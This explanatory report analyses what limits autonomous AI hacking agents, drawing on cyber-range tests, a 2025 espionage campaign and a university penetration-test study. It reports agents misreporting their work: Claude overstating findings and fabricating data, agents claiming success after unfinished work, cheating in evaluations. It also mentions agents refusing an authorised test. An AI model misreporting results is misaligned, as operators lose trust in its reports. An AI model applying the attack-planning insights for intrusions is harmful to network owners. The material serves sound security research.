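# What still limits autonomous AI hacking agents: errors, long plans, unclear goals and stealth

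## What an autonomous offensive agent is and how it is tested

An autonomous offensive agent is an AI model in a program that lets it run tools and pursue an attack objective without a person directing each step. The model is usually a general-purpose language model, like those used in chatbots. Security firms use these agents for penetration testing, in which a network's owner pays outsiders to break in and report what they find. Criminals and state-backed hackers also use them to break into networks without permission.

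A developer using the name Autumn-27 released one such tool, ARTEX, as open-source software in July 2026, intending it for authorised tests. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August in campaigns against targets including banks, governments and healthcare providers. In some intrusions, they gained administrator rights less than three hours after picking a target. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools. In an alert covered in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency wrote that attackers using these tools still rely on the same methods and target the same weaknesses. The tools let them work faster and attack more organisations by more routes.

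### The loop and the scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and any helper agents.

In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model a long document containing the objective, a list of tools and a record of what the agent has tried so far. The model writes a request, for example to list the machines that respond on part of the network. The scaffold runs the tool, adds its output to the record, and sends the updated document back to the model for its next request. A run, meaning one complete attempt, ends when the model reports that the objective is met, a person stops the run, or the run uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write.

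All the agent's information about the target is therefore text in that record. If the model misreads an output on turn 40, the misreading appears in the record on turn 41 as though it were an observation. Once the record is too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold has to cut or summarise it, and may lose something that matters later.

Scaffolds differ considerably in how much they add to a model. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes one that adds a lot. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and the framework splits the objective into smaller tasks for specialised agents, which use existing security tools. Older scanners follow a predefined list of checks, whereas ARTEX chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. The operator can watch and intervene through a dashboard. The operator must also supply the model, and the FBI found that attackers mostly choose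 cheap Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family.

A test score measures the model and scaffold together, so a poor result may be due as much to the scaffold as to the model. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that how well the two were matched changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at once.

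### The stages of an attack

Marlow Freight is an invented haulage company. It has a public booking website, a few dozen staff laptops, a file server, a payroll database on a separate section of the network, and a directory server that holds every account and controls who can log in where. In this example, the attacker wants the payroll data.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out what Marlow exposes to the internet, and notices that the booking site runs on outdated software. A flaw in that software gives the attacker initial access, which here means being able to run programs on the web server, but only with the rights of a minor account. The attacker then learns which other machines the web server can reach. A password stored on the web server also opens the file server, and the attacker uses it to move from one machine to the other, which is called lateral movement. On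 the file server, the attacker finds a way to take over an administrator's account, which is called privilege escalation. The directory server grants that account access to the payroll section, and the attacker copies the data out.

These ordered steps, from first look to final objective, make up the attack chain. Nearly every step uses something an earlier step produced. The password from the web server, for example, is useless if the attacker forgets which machine it opens. The order is clear only afterwards. During the intrusion, most files hold nothing of interest and most passwords open nothing, so the attacker has to decide repeatedly whether to continue or turn back.

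The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes an attack chain of 32 steps across four network sections and about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

### Degrees of autonomy

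People use the word "autonomous" for different arrangements. In the least autonomous, a person runs the attack and uses AI for single tasks. LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team exposed in July 2025, sent plain-language descriptions of small jobs to a hosted model and ran the code it returned. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the US research organisation MITRE, called it "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. Human operators had scripted all the control, and the model handled only low-level work.

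Under supervision, the agent carries out the steps while a person chooses the target, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong or an important decision comes up. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 worked this way, with people involved mainly at the critical decision points. Current criminal campaigns also work this way, according to the FBI. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's December announcement, describes tools that automate the work from reconnaissance to data theft while people pick the targets and supervise the runs.

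An agent works alone when it receives only an objective. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the agents had a starting machine and a goal and had to work out everything in between, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Tests can easily blur the line between a supervised agent and one working alone. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, gave an AI agent security puzzles that they had earlier set for human volunteers. The volunteers, who had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every puzzle in under an hour each, for less than $20 in all. The models were newer and an agent had replaced the chatbots, so the comparison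 cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers also occasionally stepped in to work around hung processes, a problem that an agent working alone would have to solve itself.

### Kinds of test

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string. These tasks are cheap to run many times and easy to score. AISI's tasks range from puzzles for technically minded beginners to expert ones that require a decade or more of experience. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

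A puzzle of this sort tests one skill in isolation. At Marlow it might cover only the flaw in the booking software, with the target already chosen and nothing to do afterwards. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons the institute began building whole networks. Models can also do much better on tests of separate skills than in live contests. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that 2025 models scored about 70% on security knowledge questions but 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests, where an agent must patch its own services while breaking into its opponents'.

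A cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence, tests the whole chain. Most published results come from ranges without active defenders, where no person or AI system watches the network and responds. AISI's ranges start once the attacker has network access, so they would leave out Marlow's booking site. The Last Ones also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent that set off every alert would score the same as one that set off none. AISI concluded in April 2026 that success there showed an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks, but did not establish whether agents could attack well-defended ones.

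Failures on a range are also hard to interpret. When a run stalls at step 11, AISI cannot tell from the progress curve whether the model lacked the technical skill for that step or lost track of the longer plan. More compute may also change the result, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Successes can be hard to interpret as well. The RAND team saw one model build on what a different model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how an agent completed a task.

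Zero Energy, from December 2026, is a harder kind of range. It had no planted attack path, and software on its machines automatically blocked suspicious activity. It still had no security operations team, human or AI, to monitor alerts and handle intrusions. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and an error in the network's router gave the agents a better starting position than intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to get in and then avoid or outpace anyone watching.

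AISI and Irregular, a security-testing company, use the word "hardened" for different targets, so their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can both be right. AISI applies it to Zero Energy, which the model solved in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model averaged 100% on single-skill network attack challenges but had no success against "fully hardened targets".

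Few ranges have active defenders, which is the most obvious gap in testing. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders because passive targets no longer challenge models enough, but they warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. The results also depend on the defenders' skill, so a success rate means little without a description of the defenders. An agent that evades a tired junior analyst may not evade an experienced team. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Eight months later, Zero Energy included hardening but still had no incident responders.

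A live authorised test runs the agent against a working system, with the owner's consent, instead of a simulation. AISI ran one on its own research platform in 2026. For under £150 in tokens, a frontier model found a route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' workloads and data. The route chained five independent steps, and AISI judged that a routine review would probably have missed it. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* complains that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use, and live tests help address that problem. But this test covered only one platform. The owner of a test system also decides which systems and actions are allowed, and can halt the test before it does damage. Neither limit applies in a criminal attack, and the defenders have no reason to assume that the intruder is friendly.

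Observed attacks are realistic but hard to measure. Investigators reconstruct them from traces and often cannot tell how much a person helped. They may never see attempts that failed early, so they cannot calculate a success rate. Neither CISA nor the FBI has published a count of incidents. Counts of installed software are a poor substitute. ThreatRoundup cites a tally of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles but adds that some belong to researchers and authorised testers. The attackers' own records are better evidence. Shivam reports that researchers at the security firm Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations, though the careless operators who ran them may not resemble careful ones.

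### The claim of February 2026

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The experts knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world. Agents ran irrelevant commands, which at Marlow might mean searching a server again after they had already emptied it. They lost track of the state of the operation and might, for example, forget which password opened the file server. They also failed to recover from simple errors without human help, so one dropped connection could end an intrusion that was otherwise going well.

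Part of this claim became outdated later in 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed long attack chains on AISI's simulated networks. Other parts still stand, most importantly the point about reliability against an opponent who responds. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that even Zero Energy does not prove a model could evade a capable security operations team.

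## How small errors add up over a long operation

Experts reported in February 2026 that agents failed to recover from simple errors. This matters more in longer operations. An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most of its runs, because a long attack chain gives it many chances to make a mistake that ends the run.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an attack chain has n steps, the agent succeeds at each one with probability p, and a single failure ends the run. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of success at the next, the agent completes two steps with probability p × p and the whole chain with probability pⁿ.

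The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete the whole chain in about 19% of its runs (0.95³²). To complete half of its runs, it would need to succeed at each step about 97.9% of the time (the 32nd root of 0.5), which means cutting its failure rate per step from 5% to about 2.1%.

By the same formula, an agent can complete a chain of ln(s) / ln(p) steps at a chosen success rate s. At a 50% success rate, an agent with 95% step accuracy can manage about 13 steps, one with 99% accuracy about 69, and one with 99.9% about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a single-step test, but it makes the longest feasible operation about ten times as long.

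In real intrusions, however, steps differ in difficulty, and a network often has more than one route to the target. At Marlow Freight, a password that opens nothing delays the attacker but does not end the run. Only errors that the agent cannot get past should therefore count as failures when estimating p in the formula.

### Recovery

If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that rate is 0.99, and the agent completes the 32-step chain in about 72% of runs. This is nearly four times the rate without repairs, although the agent's first attempts are no better. If it repaired only half of its errors, it would still complete 44% of runs.

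A final success rate does not show which of the two quantities is responsible. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never recovers also scores 72%. The difference matters because recovery depends on the type of error. If the agent tries Marlow's file server password on the wrong machine, it gets an error message immediately and can check where the password came from. If it misreads an output and believes a step worked, nothing prompts it to check. It may run into trouble ten steps later and then have to work out which earlier conclusion was false.

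### Time horizons and the half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit for measuring a task's length because two analysts may divide the same task into different numbers of steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, instead measures length by the time a human expert needs to complete the task. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate.

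*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as human time rises. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Both horizons measure human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

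METR counts work as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. An attack chain is a long task because each step needs the results of earlier ones, but checking a thousand unrelated machines for the same flaw is not.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's early results could be explained simply by a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has already come. Its success rate would then fall with task length as radioactive material decays over time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2 to the power −t/h, so h is the agent's half-life.

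Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

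People's success rates in the same data seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would leave them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that combining data from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

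### The gap between 50% and 80%

An easily checked prediction of the half-life model is that the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the prediction was close enough that Ord attributed the difference to noise. Later models fit less well. METR's February 2026 estimates of the time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% and 55 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 127 minutes, more than twice the measured figure. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a curve-fitting mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even with a full 20% reduction for GPT-5.2, the predicted 80% horizon would be 101 minutes.

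GPT-5.2 is no longer near the frontier. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's risk report of May 2026, which estimated the time horizons of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. According to the report, the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50% and 3 to 4 hours for 80%. The GPT-5 figures below come from a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

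| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 (February 2026 estimate) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 2 h 7 min |
| Best public models (May 2026 report) | about 12 h | about 1 h 30 min | about 3 h 50 min |

The 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon in the first row and eight times in the last, but METR considers the two trends very similar. The estimates are also too uncertain for four rows to show that the ratio is growing. For example, the range for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 61 hours.

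METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. When it released the current version of its task suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

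The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But an error that multiplied every human time by the same amount would shift the 50% and 80% horizons together, so it could not explain the gap between them.

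### Differences between tasks

A likelier explanation is that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. Across the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 4 hours 54 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes. The ratio is nearly seven to one, close to GPT-5.2's. As tasks get longer, failures on the hard ones soon bring the average success rate below 80%, but success on the easy ones keeps it above 50% for much longer.

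METR's results for individual tasks look like a mixture of this sort. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily for longer tasks.

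In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. If so, an intruder that survived the early steps at Marlow would become less and less likely to fail through its own mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot establish this. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from tasks on which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises, given a suitable spread of difficulty.

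Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence on whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. The 50% horizon for succeeding in both of two runs should then be half the ordinary one, however much tasks differ. Zhao's median estimates for the leading models in METR's records imply that the horizon shrank by less than this, by a factor of about 1.3 in the older data and 1.4 in the newer, instead of 2.

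Runs of the same task agree more often than they would under a constant hazard. Errors may pile up within a task and make later failure more likely, or a task's difficulty for the agent may grow faster than the time a person needs for it. METR's data cannot separate these explanations. The result is also fragile, because when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer data that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models departed clearly from a constant hazard. Zhao suggests testing the explanations directly by cutting the same task to several lengths and planting errors in it.

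The meaning of an offensive agent's success rate depends on why the agent fails. If errors occur at random, an agent with a 50% success rate has an even chance against any network of a given size. If some networks are harder for it than others, the same agent may break into some nearly every time and others almost never. An attacker who can pick targets would then succeed much more often than average, while one who needs a particular network might succeed far less often.

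### When one error makes the next more likely

Sinha and colleagues had already planted errors in a much simpler task. They gave AI models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

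Nearly all the models tested were close to perfect on the first step. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. An agent with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have been at 86% after 15 turns. The models became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on, whereas the compounding formula assumes constant accuracy.

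A longer record can itself make an AI model less accurate, so Sinha and colleagues separated that effect from the effect of mistakes. They rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because developers train language models largely to produce a likely continuation of a text, and another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors. Larger models coped better with long records but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

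Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a related test, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step. So following a known plan was no longer much of a limit for the best model of 2025, at least when the steps were simple sums.

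Reasoning may not solve the problem in an intrusion. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the researchers think this may be why the planted errors did no harm. Models that did not reason also did better when their history was deleted. But an agent inside Marlow's network cannot ignore its history, and a misreading recorded in that history does damage even without self-conditioning.

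Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping. Zhao lists a follow-up by Thomas Serval (2026) among the experiments that directly examine errors within a task. Serval's follow-up separates recognising duplicates, processing each item and keeping count. In hacking, self-conditioning may matter most to criminals who run cheap models with reasoning switched off to save money.

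### Retries and the cost of a success

An attacker whose run fails can start another. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the agent that completes The Last Ones in 19% of runs, five runs give a 66% chance and ten give 88%.

Retrying a single step is much more efficient than starting again. If an agent succeeds at 95% of steps and can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%. It would then complete the 32-step chain in 92% of runs. Without retries, two complete runs would give it only a 35% chance of at least one success. However, the agent can only retry a failed step if it knows that the step failed.

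The average cost of a success is the cost of one run divided by the success rate. If a run costs $100, the 19% agent costs about $516 per success, and an agent that succeeds 72% of the time costs about $138. A low success rate may therefore matter little to a criminal with cheap runs and thousands of possible victims, but it is a serious obstacle for a spy who needs one particular network and may not get a second chance.

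These calculations assume that each run is independent, but the runs in METR's records are not. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs at a given task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

Suppose GPT-5 always solves a third of roughly two-hour tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula, which assumes independent runs, gives a 97% chance of success within five runs. The actual chance is 66%, and more runs could never raise it above 67%. An attacker who gave each target up to five runs would pay for about four runs per success, compared with two if the runs were independent. Most of the extra runs would go to targets the agent could never break into.

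Zhao also checked whether runs launched at the same time agreed more than runs launched at different times, as they might if a faulty server had spoiled a whole batch. Zhao found no clear sign of this, though the test would usually have missed a modest effect. The runs more likely agree because they share a model and a task. That suggests changing something between attempts, such as the AI model, the scaffold or the route into the network. The RAND researchers saw an accidental version of this when one model used what another had left on the target.

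### Actions that allow one attempt

Retries help only where the attacker can repeat the action. At Marlow, the agent can reread a file or check again which machines the web server can reach without changing the network much. It can also practise on its own copy of the booking software as often as it likes. But other actions change the target. A failed attempt to exploit the flaw in the booking software might crash it and cut off the only way in, and a few wrong passwords might lock the account.

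A few steps that allow only one attempt can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps and can retry each failed step once will complete a 32-step operation 92% of the time. If four of those steps allow only one attempt, its success rate falls to 76%. If those four are also harder, with an 80% chance of success each, the rate falls to 38%, even though the agent completes each of the other 28 steps more than 99% of the time.

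Tests tend to understate this problem. Evaluators can reset a cyber range before each run, but on a real network the crashed service and the locked account remain, and repeated failures give defenders more to notice. METR's horizons have a similar weakness. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes a list in which METR describes how its tasks differ from real work and says that very few of them are "punishing". An agent with a long horizon on these tasks has mostly shown that it can succeed when the main consequence of a mistake is the time needed to correct it.

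## False reports of success and the cost of checking them

An agent that mistakes a failed step for a success has no reason to retry it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls it false success when an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. The paper measured this on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated personal apps, where a database shows what the agent actually changed. False success made up 75.8% of failures among agents built to announce when they were done. AppWorld does not test hacking, but a hacking agent can make the same error and usually has no such database to check against.

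### How an agent comes to report something false

Tool output is often ambiguous. A web server normally sends the status code 200 whether the page it returns is an administrator's control panel or a login form. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried default passwords, received code 200 and reported that it had logged in. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen.

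Agents may also report a success that no raw tool output supports. According to *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026), a model that has to check its own work may declare success because its account of events sounds plausible.

The agent usually decides for itself when it has finished, so one that stops halfway can submit the same confident report as one that did all the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with review tasks that required agents to read a given set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it was incomplete. On AppWorld and a similar benchmark, agents falsely claimed success more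 often on easier tasks, where they said they were done after barely looking, so difficulty is not the main reason for false reports.

Some reports are accurate but present known information as new. At Marlow Freight, an agent might find a list of depot addresses on the file server and report a serious leak, although the booking site shows the same list to every customer. Nothing in the file indicates that the list is public. Similarly, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, notes that a model trained on the change records of open-source projects may report a flaw as new when the developers quietly fixed it years ago.

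A summary can record a guess as a fact. Suppose an agent tries a password on Marlow's payroll database and gets an error that could have been a timeout, so it notes that the password might work. When the record grows too long, the scaffold shortens this note to "payroll password found". The original output is no longer in the record, and the agent has no reason to doubt the entry. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs of general-purpose agents back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. This doesn't prove the runs would have succeeded with the full record. However, in a small study with one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that summaries made an agent more willing to commit to an answer and less often right. One recurring error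 was stating ambiguous information as definite.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into networks. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts and notified affected organisations while it mapped the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

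The group had built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security software. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. At its busiest, the agent made several requests per second, far more than people could have typed. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, the hands-on steps from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value.

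People still chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to reach more machines, and decided which data to take and keep. Their reviews were short. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

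Claude frequently overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to validate every claim, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an outside analysis of the case, adds that this checking slowed the campaign.

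The 80–90% figure is the share of the work the agent did, and some of that work was worthless. Anthropic did not say how many claims were false or how much total time was spent checking them. In its two examples, the operator's share of the time is about 3–5%, well below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. Checking results and choosing targets may each account for part of the difference. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank's memo on the report, notes that nobody outside knows what the operation achieved.

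### ARTEMIS and the ten professionals

Measuring an error rate requires a test in which someone checks every claim. Lin and colleagues ran such a test on the live computer science network of a large research university, which has about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten security professionals, paid them $2,000 each and scored up to ten hours of their work. They gave the same target to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a new scaffold they built (not ARTEX, the tool that criminals use). The study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but its models date from 2025.

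In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and hands jobs to helper agents. Before the system reports a finding, a triage module checks that it is relevant and new, then tries to reproduce it. The researchers tested one version that used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout and another that used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They scored valid findings by technical difficulty and severity.

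| Rank (of 15) | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

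The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, beat two. Three of the existing agents are not ranked because they found nothing. Two of them refused the task and one stalled during reconnaissance.

The professionals were much more accurate. Of their 71 findings, 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which only 15 were valid, even after the triage module had screened them. Both of the mixed version's rejected reports claimed access to other systems, and the agent had rated one high severity and the other critical. The GPT-5 version had five reports rejected. One claimed that default passwords worked on a device, and one repeated an earlier finding. The other three said that parts of a web application were open to anyone. That may well have been true, but the researchers did not accept it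 as a vulnerability.

ARTEMIS was also weak at tasks that needed a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS searched online for known flaws in the remote-control software, submitted minor configuration problems and moved on. With hints, the GPT-5 version found this weakness and three others it had missed, so it probably had more trouble recognising them than exploiting them. Working in text did help ARTEMIS with an old server that modern browsers would not load. Both versions broke into it, and none of the professionals did.

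The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour in model fees and the mixed version about $59, compared with roughly $60 an hour for a professional tester. The conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The study had too few participants to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

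### What a false report costs

If each report takes c minutes to check and a share v of the reports is valid, a person spends an average of c / v minutes checking reports for every valid one. At 30 minutes per check, this is 37 minutes for the mixed version of ARTEMIS and 55 minutes for the GPT-5 version. If only 10% of an agent's reports were valid, it would be five hours.

The cost of checking reports can change which agent is the better buy. Over the ten hours that Lin and colleagues scored, the GPT-5 version cost about $182 and produced six valid findings, or $30 each. The mixed version cost about $590 and produced nine, or $66 each. Both versions submitted 11 reports. If a person paid $60 an hour needs an hour to check each one, checking adds $660 to each bill, and both versions end up at about $140 per valid finding. The GPT-5 version then loses its price advantage, and the mixed version's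 findings scored higher.

The share of valid reports also depends on how many of the target's machines have real flaws. In a network of 8,000 machines, ten of them flawed, an agent might find all ten but also wrongly flag 1% of the sound machines (a 1% false-positive rate). That would add about 80 false reports, so only one report in nine would be valid. At 30 minutes per report, a person would need 45 hours to check them all, or four and a half hours per real flaw. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, there would be about eight false reports, and the time per real flaw would drop to 54 minutes.

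Suppose instead that the network's owner had fixed nine of the ten flaws. The agent with the 1% rate would still flag about 80 sound machines, and a person would spend 40 hours checking to find one real flaw. So an agent's reports become less trustworthy as its targets become better defended, even if the agent doesn't change. For the same reason, an agent looks more accurate on a practice network with many planted flaws than it would be on a well-maintained network.

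### Claims that a machine can test

A scaffold can test some claims as soon as the agent makes them. It can try to log in with a password the agent reports for Marlow's file server. If the agent claims it can run programs on the web server, the scaffold can check whether such a program sends back an agreed message. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a system for proving that flaws in web software are real, relies on such independent checks. It warns that a model judging its own exploit may claim success without evidence.

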